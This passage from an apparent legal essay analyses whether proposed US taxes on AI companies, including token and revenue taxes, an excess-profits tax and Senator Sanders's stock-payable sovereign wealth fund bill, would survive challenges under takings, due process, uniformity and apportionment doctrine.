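A permanent 100% tax is the one case where nobody can be confident of the outcome. The model company would keep its chips and its shareholders would keep their votes, but the right to income would be gone, and a $1,000 share would become nearly worthless. *Brushaber*'s exception for confiscation probably covers such a tax, if it covers any.

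### Taxing the past

Companies can plan around a tax they know about, so courts look more closely at one that applies to what they have already done. But Congress may usually tax retroactively over a short period. The income tax in *Brushaber* became law in October 1913 and applied to income from March of that year, and the Court upheld it.

*United States v. Carlton* (1994) set the modern test for retroactive taxes. In 1986 Congress created a generous estate tax deduction for selling shares to an employee ownership plan. An executor bought shares with the estate's money and sold them to such a plan at a loss, because the deduction was worth much more. Congress had not meant to reward this, and in 1987 it amended the law retroactively, so the executor lost the deduction despite having followed the rules as they stood. Glogower recounts that the Court upheld the amendment because Congress's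 purpose was neither illegitimate nor arbitrary and the period of retroactivity was "modest".

The Court did not say how many years would be too many. Several state courts have struck down state taxes that went back more than a year, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal tax for this reason in modern times. The best precedent for taxing further back is a one-time 2017 tax on profits that American-owned companies had kept abroad, in some cases for decades. A federal appeals court held that the tax did not violate due process. The taxpayers had dropped the due process argument by the time the case reached the Supreme Court as *Moore v. United States* (2024), so the Court left the question open.

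*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) shows that a law requiring a company to pay money can fail in court. Eastern had left coal mining in the 1960s. In 1992 Congress ordered it and other past and present coal companies to help pay for retired miners' health care. Eastern's share came to between $50 million and $100 million. The company won by five votes to four, but the five justices who sided with it disagreed on the legal grounds.

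| Justices | Was it a taking? | Did it violate due process? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor, Rehnquist, Scalia and Thomas | Yes. The burden was severe, disproportionate and extremely retroactive | Did not decide | Eastern wins |
| Kennedy | No. The law created a debt and took no identified property | Yes, because it reached so far back | Eastern wins |
| Breyer, Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg | No. The law created an ordinary liability to pay money | No | Eastern loses |

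As the table shows, Kennedy and the four dissenters formed a second majority, agreeing that the Takings Clause does not apply to a plain duty to pay money. Breyer asked in dissent why, if the clause covered an order that A pay B, it would not also cover a tax, which is an order that A pay the government.

Kades sharply criticizes this distinction. Neither Kennedy nor Breyer cited a precedent for it, and a company that owes $100 million may have to sell a factory to pay, which leaves it no better off than if the government had taken the factory. This is a fair criticism of the economics, but the distinction has had considerable influence. In *Commonwealth Edison v. United States* (2001), the appeals court that hears most takings claims against the federal government relied on those five votes to reject a claim by electricity companies that had to help pay for the cleanup of uranium plants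 they had used years earlier.

A frontier AI developer would therefore probably lose a takings claim against a cash tax. It would have a better chance under due process, but only if the tax were seriously retroactive. Suppose that in 2035 Congress wanted $80 billion from the model company to retrain people who had lost their jobs to AI between 2026 and 2030. If Congress charged the company for its conduct in those years, the company could compare its case to *Eastern*. The comparison would be imperfect, since the company would still be selling AI, whereas Eastern had left coal long before. If Congress instead taxed the company's 2035 profits to raise the same $80 billion, the retroactivity problem would disappear, even though the money went to the same people.

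### Singling out one industry

Congress has already taxed the windfall of a single industry. In the 1970s the government controlled the price of American crude oil. According to a Justice Department brief, the controlled price ranged from $5.86 to $13.06 a barrel when the world price had risen to nearly $20. President Carter decided to lift the controls to encourage exploration. Owners of existing wells would then receive far more than they had expected when they drilled, so Carter asked Congress to tax the difference.

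The 1980 windfall profit tax on crude oil applied to each barrel. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Finds That Windfall Profit Tax on Crude Is 'No Cash Cow'* describes it as an excise on the gap between the market price and a 1979 base price, adjusted for inflation. A barrel with a base price of $13 that sold for $20 had a windfall of $7, and at the top rate of 70% the producer owed $4.90. Congress set high rates on oil that producers would pump anyway and lower rates on oil they might otherwise leave in the ground. It could have taxed the companies' extra net income instead, but seems to have thought a tax on barrels would be simpler to enforce.

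Independent producers paid the tax and sued for refunds. They argued that Congress had broken the constitutional rule that excises be "uniform throughout the United States" by exempting some oil from the far north, mostly in Alaska. A district court in Wyoming agreed and struck down the entire tax, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983). The Court explained that a tax is uniform if it applies in the same way wherever the taxed thing is found. Congress has wide freedom to choose what to tax and may distinguish between similar classes. It may even define a class by geography if it has neutral reasons, and the Court found that it had such reasons here. An average onshore well in Alaska cost about $3.2 million, compared with $292,000 in Louisiana, the next most expensive state in the figures before the Court.

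A tax on AI revenue would pass this test easily. The Heritage Foundation's *Uniformity Clause* reads *Ptasynski* to mean that any tax whose subject Congress defines without reference to geography is uniform, even if most of the companies paying it have their headquarters around San Francisco. A tax on "AI companies in California" would be more vulnerable to challenge because it defines its subject by geography.

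In *Ptasynski*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether the oil tax, which lasted eight years, was a taking, because the producers did not make that argument there. The case is evidence of how much freedom Congress has to choose what to tax.

An AI company could also argue that taxing AI but not other software is unfair. For ordinary economic legislation, equal protection requires only a legitimate purpose and some rational basis for the distinction. In *Magnano*, the Court thought butter and margarine were obviously different enough to tax differently, and frontier AI differs from other software at least as much. Glogower notes that the Court has reserved the power to act against "clear and hostile discriminations against particular persons and classes". That power might apply to a revenue threshold that Congress chose so that only one unpopular developer had to pay.

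Recent lawsuits over drug prices suggest that courts have not become more sympathetic to targeted companies. Since 2022, makers of certain expensive medicines have had to negotiate prices with Medicare, pay an excise tax, or withdraw their products from Medicare and Medicaid. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2026), an advocacy group that supports the government in one of these cases, lists rulings against the companies, including three from appeals courts in 2025. Those courts reasoned that the companies could stop doing business with the government. An AI developer could not avoid a general tax by doing the same, so the rulings support such a tax only indirectly.

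The outcome of a free-speech challenge is harder to predict. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, partly because an exemption left only a few large papers to pay it. A tax on tokens with a threshold that spares small companies somewhat resembles that tax. The government could respond that tokens also make up computer code and customer-service replies, and that nobody has settled whether a model's output is its developer's speech. A tax on profits would mostly avoid the free-speech question.

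### Epstein's objection

The law professor Richard Epstein thinks courts have long been wrong about when a tax is a taking. In *Takings* (1985), he argued that a tax is a forced exchange like any other, so the government must give people something of equal value in return. For a tax, that is the benefit of living under a working government. If those benefits grow roughly in line with income, a flat tax compensates everyone. On this view, a progressive tax is an uncompensated taking because it takes more from the rich than it gives back.

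*The Curse of 'Penn Central'* (Epstein, 2026) applies the same principle to regulation: "The more the government takes, the more the government has to pay." The essay relies on *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), in which the Court warned about "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens". Under this theory, a tax that only AI developers pay would be easy to challenge, even at a rate of 2%. The exception would be a tax that made a company pay for the kind of harm the law already treats as a nuisance, such as pollution from a data centre's generators. Losing one's job to a cheaper competitor has never counted as a nuisance, so a tax to pay for lost jobs would not qualify.

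Massey reports that most academics dismissed Epstein's book. The courts have not adopted its view of taxation either, and *Brushaber* had rejected the attack on progressive rates almost seventy years before the book appeared. A lower court would therefore reject Epstein's argument, but this doesn't show that he is wrong.

A better answer is that the theory forbids too much. Kades points out in *The Natural Property Rights Straitjacket* that the argument against progressive taxes applies equally to regressive ones, which take a smaller share from people with higher incomes. The Social Security payroll tax is regressive at the top because it stops at a ceiling on earnings. Funding schools with property taxes would also be suspect, since many people who pay them have no children in the schools. A reading of the Constitution that allows almost nothing except a flat tax is hard to reconcile with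 a clause that gives Congress a general power to tax. The theory also depends on measuring how much each taxpayer benefits from government, which nobody knows how to do. An AI developer gets a great deal from courts, patents, public research and an educated workforce, and it isn't obvious that those benefits rise only in proportion to its profits.

*Armstrong* gives Epstein less support than the quotation suggests. In that case, the government took unfinished boats on which suppliers had a legal claim, and the claim became worthless. The suppliers lost rights in specific property rather than money through a tax. Still, Epstein is right that the Court's stated principle is about fairness between people and gives little reason to exempt a tax on five companies, and anyone who objects to the tax on Bill Gates already accepts part of that argument.

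### The token tax and the AI Horizon Fund

In August 2026 Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill to tax major AI companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise as unemployment does. The money would create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, and child and elder care.

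If the model company had AI revenue of $40 billion this year, the revenue option would cost it $1.2 billion, even though it is losing $10 billion. The token option would cost more only if the company's tokens were worth over one and a half times its revenue. That could happen if the company gave many tokens away and the law still counted them at full price.

The bill almost certainly imposes a tax. Few companies would pay it, and the money has a particular purpose, so two of Glogower's signs are present to some degree. But the bill taxes an activity rather than a specific asset, and a national jobs programme is a much broader purpose than a road. The starting rates are far too low to raise a question under *Magnano*, and the company's losses would not matter. Because the tax applies to future sales, it is not retroactive.

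The tax's oddest feature is that its rate rises with unemployment, even in a recession that has nothing to do with AI. A company could fairly complain, but Congress needs only a rational basis, and raising more money for jobs when more people need them is reasonable. Free speech is probably the more serious risk, and it mainly concerns the token option. Congress could drop that option and keep the tax on revenue.

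Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced in September, would create separate taxes on digital advertising revenue, on AI usage measured by the data generated, and on the "excess profits" of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The proceeds would go into a fund for training, small businesses and higher unemployment benefits. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and pay it back over time. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

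The advertising tax would apply to a broader group of companies, including those that did not build frontier models. It also taxes the business of publishing messages, so it shares the free-speech risk of the usage tax. The earmarked fund is no more of a problem than the jobs programme in the House bill.

The excess profits tax comes closest to sharing a windfall. The model company would owe nothing under it this year. If the tax took 50% of profit above $100 billion, the company would owe $50 billion in its $200 billion year, on top of $42 billion in ordinary corporate tax. Together the two taxes would take 46% of its profit, which is high but well within what *Magnano* allows. Congress taxed excess profits in both world wars and the Korean War, although those taxes applied to business in general.

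Calling profits "excess" is harder to defend for AI than it was for oil. In 1980 Congress could measure the gain from an official price, and the gain had clearly come from a change of policy and a rise in the world price. AI developers have never had a controlled price, and some of their profit will be a return on very risky investment. Congress would have to choose a baseline, perhaps a fixed return on capital or an average of earlier years. Using earlier years would not make the tax retroactive in any troubling sense, because *Brushaber* quoted with approval a ruling that Congress may measure a new tax by the previous year's income. Even if a poorly chosen baseline made the tax bad policy, a court would be very unlikely to call it a taking.

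## Testing a tax paid in company stock

The model company has no profit to tax this year, but it can still issue shares. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reports that Senator Sanders told the Senate on 1 June 2026 he wanted to tax AI companies' stock, which he called "far more valuable" than their profits. Such a tax could give the public a large stake in AI before the profits arrive. But it is much harder to defend in court than a cash tax, because it makes the government a part-owner of the business.

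### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. A company would owe the tax once its yearly revenue from AI passed $200 million. The bill's definition of AI business covers data centres, chips and other computing hardware, advanced robotics, and any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so chipmakers and cloud companies would pay along with frontier developers.

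A company pays by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury holds 50% of every class of its stock, including any founders' shares with extra votes. This duty overrides any charter limit on new shares and any right of shareholders to approve them. A company with other lines of business must split off its AI business within 90 days, and it pays only in shares of that business.

The shares go into a fund run by seven commissioners. The president picks the commissioners from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House supply, and the Senate confirms them. At most four may belong to the same party. The commissioners vote the fund's shares and use them to put as many directors as they can on each company's board. Those directors must promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicts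 with the company's financial interests, and other shareholders cannot sue them for doing so.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the businesses it covers are worth about $14 trillion. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

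The source of the fund's cash is less clear. The tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026), points out that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise money. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its half of the model company would shrink to about 39% in five years and 30% in ten.

The Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed it there in mid-August. It had no co-sponsors at the start, according to The Center Square, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although Sanders can reintroduce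 it.

### What the tax does to a shareholder

The Treasury has to hold 50% of the company after the new shares exist, so the company must issue as many new shares as it already has. A company with *N* shares must issue *fN*/(1 − *f*) new ones to give a fund a fraction *f* of the company. The table applies this formula to the model company's 1 billion shares. The last row uses the bill's penalty rate for a company that pays too little.

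| Fund's stake | New shares | Value of each share | Stake of an investor who had 10% | Value of that investor's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1,000 | 10% | $100 billion |
| 5% | 52.6 million | $950 | 9.5% | $95 billion |
| 20% | 250 million | $800 | 8% | $80 billion |
| 50% | 1,000 million | $500 | 5% | $50 billion |
| 60% | 1,500 million | $400 | 4% | $40 billion |

The stock tax comes on top of the ordinary corporate tax. In its $200 billion year, the model company would first pay $42 billion to the Treasury. If it then paid out the rest, the fund and the private shareholders would get $79 billion each, and the public would receive about 60% of the profit in total.

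Sanders calls the tax one-time, but the company must also give the fund a free share for every share it issues later, including shares for employees. Suppose the model company has paid the tax and then sells $10 billion of stock to cover this year's loss. It has to sell about 20.2 million shares at $495 and give the fund another 20.2 million. The fund gains $5 billion and the other existing shareholders lose $5 billion. Without the free shares, they would have lost nothing, because the company would have received full value for the stock it sold. For a developer that depends on outside investment, this amounts to a 50% tax on raising money, with no end date.

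### The oyster precedent

The idea for the bill came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), they proposed a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in stock. They left the rate to Congress but did not want the government to get a controlling stake.

The first argument in the legal defence of a tax paid in company stock is that people have always paid some taxes in things other than cash. American governments already accept land and other property as payment for tax debts, and a Massachusetts scheme lets residents over 60 work off part of their property tax.

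Their best precedent is a case about oyster shells. By the 1920s, packers in Maryland were stripping the beds in Chesapeake Bay faster than the oysters could recover, and experts advised the state to put empty shells back because young oysters need them to grow on. A 1927 law therefore required each packer to buy a $25 licence and hand over at least 10% of the season's shells, or their cash value if the state preferred. Leonard & Leonard, a firm that had packed 50,000 bushels the year before, offered the $25 but refused to give up any shells, arguing that the state was taking its property without compensation.

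The firm lost in the Supreme Court in *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929). Everyone agreed that Maryland could have taxed packers 10% of the value of their shells in cash. The Court found nothing in the Constitution to stop the state from demanding the shells themselves, since "The result to him is not materially different." It added that shells were "ordinary articles of commerce" to a packer, desirable only because they could be turned into money.

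Bearer-Friend and Polcz apply the same reasoning to the Sanders bill in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* (2026). They argue that the Court let Maryland collect shells because it regarded them, like cash, as ordinary articles of commerce, and that company stock "readily fits within this paradigm".

But the Court also relied on facts that would not help defend an AI tax. The shells were not worth much, and the state used them to rebuild the beds on which the packers depended. Maryland also took a tenth of a season's shells, which Leonard & Leonard was about to sell anyway, rather than a share of the firm itself. The shells gave the state no say in how the firm packed oysters.

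Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that issuing new shares dilutes the value of the old ones but doesn't confiscate them. That accurately describes what happens to the share certificates, but an investor with 100 million of the model company's shares is equally badly off either way. If the government seized half of them, the investor would have 50 million out of 1,000 million. If the company instead issued 1,000 million new shares to the government, the investor would have 100 million out of 2,000 million. In both cases the stake is 5%, worth $50 billion, with the same votes and dividends. If the company merged every two shares into one after paying the tax, nobody could tell from the share register whether Congress had chosen to seize shares or to require new ones.

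The distinction might still matter in court. A company that issues shares for free loses no cash or equipment, so the government could argue that the company has suffered no loss. It could also tell shareholders that it has taken none of their shares. It is hard to imagine a court accepting both arguments, since together they imply that $500 billion changed hands and nobody lost any property.

### Are shares as good as money?

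In their case for a tax in kind, Bearer-Friend and Polcz call fungibility the "most substantial hurdle." Property is fungible if one unit is as good as another, as with banknotes or barrels of the same oil. The test comes from Kades's reading of *Eastern Enterprises*, under which a general duty to pay money is a tax but a demand for a specific, irreplaceable asset is a taking. No court has decided whether listed shares count as fungible under this test, although financial firms often treat them as equivalent to cash.

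A hundred listed shares would probably count as fungible, but half of a company's shares might not. Nobody could sell 1 billion shares of the model company in a week at close to the market price, while a buyer who wanted control might pay more than that price. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so the Treasury would have to estimate their value from private deals.

*Sharing the Algorithm* notes in a footnote that it is uncertain whether a government can state a tax debt in something other than money, which may be the article's most useful point for anyone drafting a bill. Courts have long allowed governments to measure a tax by property that isn't cash, as with a tax on houses, and to accept payment in property. Under the Sanders bill, however, the debt itself is stated in shares, and the model company never owes a sum in dollars.

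### Somin's case that it is a taking

The law professor Ilya Somin attacked the plan in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), before Sanders published its text. Somin argues that stock is private property, so a government that acquires half of it without paying has taken it, whatever Congress calls the transaction. If calling it a tax were enough, he says, Congress could take over your house by imposing a tax payable in the right to use it.

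Somin also argues that taking half instead of the whole makes no difference, and cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982). A New York law required landlords to let cable companies attach equipment to their buildings, normally for a single payment of one dollar. The equipment on Jean Loretto's apartment building was a thin cable and a few metal boxes. The Supreme Court held that any permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, however small the space.

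*Loretto* is good authority that even a small occupation can be a taking, but it concerned physical space, and the fund's shares would not occupy any. Even with physical space, forcing owners to let other people in is not always a taking. In *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980), the Court allowed California to make a shopping centre let students collect signatures there.

Somin's comparison with half a house is more persuasive, and it still holds now that the bill's text has been published. If a couple owned a house equally and the state added itself to the deed as the owner of half, nobody would say that it had merely diluted them. Both of their names would still be on the deed, but each of them would own a quarter of the house instead of half.

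Somin thinks the bill is clearly a taking rather than a tax because the government wants control. A tax leaves the owner in charge of what remains, whereas Sanders wants the public to have a say in how AI companies behave. By this standard, Somin considers the Trump administration's pressing of companies for shares "less obviously unconstitutional", though he dislikes that too.

This argument is strong against a 50% voting stake but weaker against small or non-voting stakes. Somin accepts that the line between a tax and a taking can be fuzzy and doesn't try to locate it. The essay also doesn't mention the raisin case, which would help its argument more than *Loretto* does.

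### Raisins are not like oysters

The federal government used to prop up raisin prices by keeping part of the crop off the market. Each year, a committee set the share that growers had to hand over, which was 47% in one season and 30% in the next. The committee paid nothing in advance, though growers could receive any money left after the government disposed of the raisins. Marvin and Laura Horne, California farmers, refused to hand over their share. The government fined them the market value of the missing raisins and added a penalty.

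The Hornes won in the Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, such as crops or cars, just as it must when it takes land. The Court treated the scheme as a clear physical taking because, as Justia's *Horne v. Dep't of Agriculture* (2015) puts it, "Actual raisins are transferred." The growers' claim to any leftover money might reduce the compensation, but the scheme was still a taking. SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) records the vote as 5–4, but the justices split mainly over compensation, and eight of the nine agreed that there had been a taking.

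This is awkward for the Sanders bill, under which the government would acquire half of each company's stock without paying. Shares are personal property under Delaware law. Law professors Echeverria and Blumm (2016) expected the decision to have consequences far beyond raisins and mentioned patents among the property it might affect.

It also weakens the oyster precedent. The government relied on *Leonard* to defend the raisin scheme, but Chief Justice Roberts replied that "Raisins are not like oysters", The New York Times reported. Maryland owned its wild oysters until it let people harvest them, so it was only keeping part of its own property, whereas the raisins belonged to the growers. The bill's findings call AI a "public resource", which would make it more like the oysters, but no law has ever given the government ownership of AI models or the companies that build them.

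Roberts's account of the older case is not entirely convincing. According to the opinion in *Leonard*, some of the oysters came from Virginia and New Jersey, so Maryland can't have owned those. In 1929 the Court relied on the similarity between a tax in shells and a tax in cash, and hardly discussed who had owned the oysters. Still, lower courts will follow the Supreme Court's later reading. The 2026 essay by Bearer-Friend and Polcz relies on *Leonard* without mentioning *Horne*, which makes their case look stronger than it is.

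The government would have two decent replies. First, the raisin scheme was not a tax, and the Court did not say Congress could never use its taxing power to collect goods. Second, the Hornes had to give up existing raisins, while no shareholder of the model company has to give up an existing share. That difference in form could matter under the Court's own reasoning. When the government objected that it could lawfully have limited how many raisins growers sold, which might have cost them just as much, Roberts answered that the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends".

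A court would probably still hold that the Sanders tax is a taking. The new shares have value only because they take over part of the old shares' claim on the company, and the government gains exactly what the shareholders lose. But no court has faced this question, and this prediction is much less certain than the prediction that a cash tax would survive.

If the shareholders did win, the government would owe them about $500 billion, and the bill would no longer redistribute anything. If the government paid the company instead, it would have to pay $1 trillion for its 1 billion new shares to keep every old share at $1,000. It would then own half of a company worth $2 trillion.

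### Taking more than the tax debt

Geraldine Tyler owed about $15,000 in property tax, interest and penalties on a flat in Minneapolis. Hennepin County seized the flat, sold it for $40,000 and kept all the money. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that she had a valid takings claim. The county could sell the flat to collect what she owed but could not keep the extra $25,000.

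Bearer-Friend and Polcz correctly cite *Tyler* as confirming that a government may seize property to settle a tax bill. But a court can only tell whether the government took too much if the amount owed is set separately from the property taken. In *Tyler*, the county took too much because it kept $40,000 to settle a $15,000 debt. Under the Sanders bill, the company's debt is 50% of its stock, so the stock collected always equals the amount owed. Minnesota could have made the same defense if it had defined the homeowner's tax as her entire flat. The Court would surely have rejected that defense, since it warned in *Tyler* that a state cannot escape the Takings Clause by redefining property.

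The penalty for underpayment is even more open to constitutional challenge. If a company remits too little stock, the bill raises the fund's stake from 50% to 60%, no matter how small the shortfall. If the model company mistakenly issued 999 million shares instead of 1,000 million, the shortfall would be worth about $500 million. But the company would have to issue another 501 million shares, which would cost its private shareholders about $100 billion. It could challenge this as an excessive fine as well as a taking. An exception in existing tax law for honest mistakes might prevent the worst results, but Congress would be wise to make the penalty proportionate.

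### If a court weighs the burden instead

Under *Horne* and *Loretto*, the government must pay whenever it appropriates or physically occupies property, and the amount of property affects only how much it owes. Courts judge most claims about regulation by a more flexible test, from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court held that the refusal was not a taking. It considered how much the restriction cost the owners, how far it upset the reasonable expectations behind their investment, and what kind of government action it was.

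A court might use this test if it treated dilution as a burden on shareholders rather than an appropriation. The loss of half a share's value would count against the government but would not settle the case. In *Concrete Pipe v. Construction Laborers Pension Trust* (1993), the Court found no taking even though a company had to pay a pension fund a sum that the company put at 46% of its shareholders' equity.

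Investors' expectations would count in the shareholders' favour, at least for those who invested before 2026. Anyone who invests in a frontier developer should expect new taxes and safety rules, but few would have expected the government to become a half-owner. People who bought shares after Sanders announced the plan have a weaker complaint, since the price they paid presumably reflected some small risk that it would pass.

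The type of action is the biggest problem for the government. In *Penn Central*, New York stopped the station's owners from building but did not acquire any part of the station. A tax paid in stock would give the government shares, along with their votes and dividends. So the government could easily lose under *Penn Central* too, although it would have a real chance of winning.

The choice of test matters most for a small tax. If Congress imposed the 5% stake that Altman suggested, an investor with 10% of the model company would lose $5 billion of a $100 billion holding. Under *Penn Central*, the government would very likely win. Under *Horne*, it might have to pay for every share it took, because taking even a small part of someone's property requires compensation. Cutting the rate from 50% to 5% therefore makes the tax much safer under *Penn Central* but hardly changes the risk under *Horne*.

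### Control is harder to defend than stock

A stock tax need not cost shareholders more than a cash tax. Suppose Congress demanded $500 billion in cash from the model company. The company doesn't have the money, so it sells 1 billion new shares to investors at $500 each and gives the proceeds to the Treasury. The old shareholders are left with half of a company worth $1 trillion, as they would be under the Sanders bill. Under *Magnano*, a court would probably not call the cash demand a taking just because of its size, although a tax on a company's value would also have to satisfy the apportionment rule.

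In practice, no company could sell that much stock at once without driving down the price, so the stock tax might even be better for shareholders than a cash tax. The difference is that under the bill, the new shares go to a single holder with half the votes and a legal duty to put other goals ahead of profit, rather than to many investors who want the company to make money.

With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority. It would not have a majority itself, but it would normally win board elections because many small shareholders never vote. Delaware law ordinarily protects minority shareholders by requiring a shareholder who controls a company to treat them fairly. The bill removes much of this protection when the fund's directors act for its public goals.

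Suppose these directors delay a new model because they think it is dangerous, and profit in the good year falls from $200 billion to $160 billion. The delay might be wise, and Congress could have ordered it through an ordinary safety law. But the private shareholders would bear about half the loss and could not ask a court whether the directors had treated them fairly. Each of their shares therefore loses some legal protection in addition to being diluted.

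Non-voting shares would avoid most of this. A fund with half the model company's stock but no votes would collect half of any dividends, which is close to what a 50% tax on dividends would do. The government would still have to address *Horne*, but it could argue much more plausibly that it was collecting revenue. However, Bearer-Friend and Polcz want the public to have a voice in the boardroom, partly so that companies take discrimination by AI systems more seriously, and non-voting shares would not provide one.

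Avi-Yonah thinks control is the main advantage of the proposal, but that it would give the government too little of it. A large shareholding also has a political drawback, because voters may blame the government if a company it partly owns causes serious harm. Avi-Yonah would prefer a "golden share", which lets the government veto important decisions, or rules like those for electricity and water companies. The government already has a golden share in US Steel, but it got that share through an agreement when a Japanese company bought the firm.

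Regulation is the safer of these options under the Takings Clause, though Avi-Yonah does not discuss takings. American governments have supervised the prices and services of public utilities for more than a century, and courts normally ask only whether the owners can still earn a fair return. A golden share imposed by statute would be a new kind of claim on the company, and a court might ask why the government needed to own a share if regulation could achieve the same thing. Congress could regulate AI companies for safety and tax them in cash for revenue without making the government a shareholder.

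Avi-Yonah also recalls the economist Dean Baker's older suggestion that companies give the government stock instead of paying corporate tax. At today's 21% rate, the model company would issue about 266 million shares. In the $200 billion year, the fund would receive $42 billion if the company paid out all its profit, the same amount as the tax the stock replaced. This would be much easier to defend than the Sanders bill because shareholders would exchange one burden for another of roughly equal size, but it would raise little or no extra money from AI.

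### Letting the company choose

A cash tax that the company may choose to pay in stock would avoid several of these problems. Suppose Congress imposed a one-time tax on large AI companies of 5% of their market value and allowed them to pay in new shares. The model company would owe $50 billion. It could borrow the money, sell shares to investors, or issue shares to the fund.

The debt would now be in dollars, so a court could check that the government had not collected more than it was owed, as in *Tyler*. The fungibility problem would mostly disappear, because the government would be demanding money. The government also would not be appropriating anybody's shares, since a company that did not want the fund as a shareholder could pay in cash. *Koontz* offers some support by analogy, because the Court said there that an agency may propose an otherwise unlawful condition if it also offers the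 landowner at least one lawful alternative.

An elective tax is owed in cash to begin with, and that cash tax has to be valid in its own right. A company might argue that the Hornes had a similar choice, since they could keep their raisins by paying the fine, but that fine was a punishment for refusing to hand over raisins the government had no right to.

The company must also have a real choice between paying in cash and paying in stock. If a $500 billion bill were due next month, the model company could in practice pay only in stock, and a court might then treat the cash option as a sham. A $50 billion bill payable over several years would be much harder to challenge in court.

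The statute would have to specify how to value the shares. If it used the price after the new shares are issued, $950, the company would issue 52.6 million shares and the fund would own 5%. If it used the earlier price of $1,000, the company would issue only 50 million shares and the fund would own about 4.8%, worth $47.6 billion, so a company could save $2.4 billion by paying in stock instead of cash. An unlisted company would need an independent valuation, which it would almost certainly dispute.

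The bigger drawback is that the company would choose whichever option was better for its existing shareholders. Directors who privately expected the $200 billion year would try to pay in cash, because they would think the shares worth far more than $1,000. Directors who thought the market had overvalued the company would be happy to pay in stock. Developers short of cash might have to give up shares anyway, but the fund would tend to miss the companies with the largest windfalls ahead of them. Congress could offer a discount for paying in stock, but the discount would have to be modest. If a company owed $50 billion in cash but could settle with $10 billion of shares, it would have good reason to argue that the government had wanted the shares all along.

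## Testing a federal tax on ownership: the apportionment rule

Letting a company pay in cash or shares does not settle whether Congress may tax its value. The Constitution separates direct taxes, which fall on people or property, from indirect taxes, which fall on activities and transactions. Congress can charge an indirect tax at one rate across the country. It must apportion a direct tax, which means dividing the total among the states by population (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

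In practice, the apportionment rule sometimes protects owners better than the Takings Clause does, although it is not a property clause and has nothing to do with compensation. An unapportioned direct tax is void, whether the rate is 1% or 50%, and the people who paid it can get their money back. When a takings claim succeeds, the government normally keeps the shares and pays the owners compensation.

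### Why so few taxes can satisfy the rule

A hypothetical country has two states, East and West, with equal populations. Residents of West own nine-tenths of the model company's shares, and residents of East own the rest. Congress wants to raise $50 billion from a tax on the shares, and a uniform rate of 5% would raise that amount. Because the populations are equal, each state has to supply half.

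| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Shares its residents own | $900 billion | $100 billion |
| Amount the state must supply | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Resulting tax rate | 2.8% | 25% |
| Tax on $1 million of shares | About $28,000 | $250,000 |

The rate is nine times as high in East, the state with fewer AI fortunes. Shareholders in East could escape the higher rate by moving to West, but those who stayed would together still owe $25 billion. If half of East's shares left with their owners, the rate on the remainder would double to 50%.

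Apportionment makes a large enough tax impossible. To collect half the value of the company, Congress would need $250 billion from East, whose residents own only $100 billion of its shares. Congress could raise at most $200 billion from the two states combined, and doing so would take the full value of East residents' shares. In a country of fifty states, the limit would depend on the state with the fewest AI shares per person.

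In *Pollock* (1895), the Supreme Court described a partial remedy. Congress could tell each state what it owed and let the state choose how to raise the money. East might then pay its $25 billion out of sales tax, but people with no AI shares would be paying a tax meant for shareholders. Unsurprisingly, Congress appears to have passed no apportioned tax since the Civil War.

### What counts as a direct tax

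Almost everything therefore depends on whether a tax is direct. The Constitution gives only one example, a capitation, which is a fixed tax on each person. When the Supreme Court upheld an unapportioned tax on carriages in *Hylton v. United States* (1796), several justices suggested that the only other direct tax was a tax on land. On that view, Congress could tax company shares at a single national rate.

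The Court took a much broader view of direct taxes in *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895). Congress had passed an income tax the year before, and Charles Pollock, a shareholder in a trust company, sued to stop the company from paying it. The Court held that taxes on personal property, which includes shares, and taxes on the income from property are both direct. It struck down the whole income tax, because without investment income it would have become "a tax on occupations and labor".

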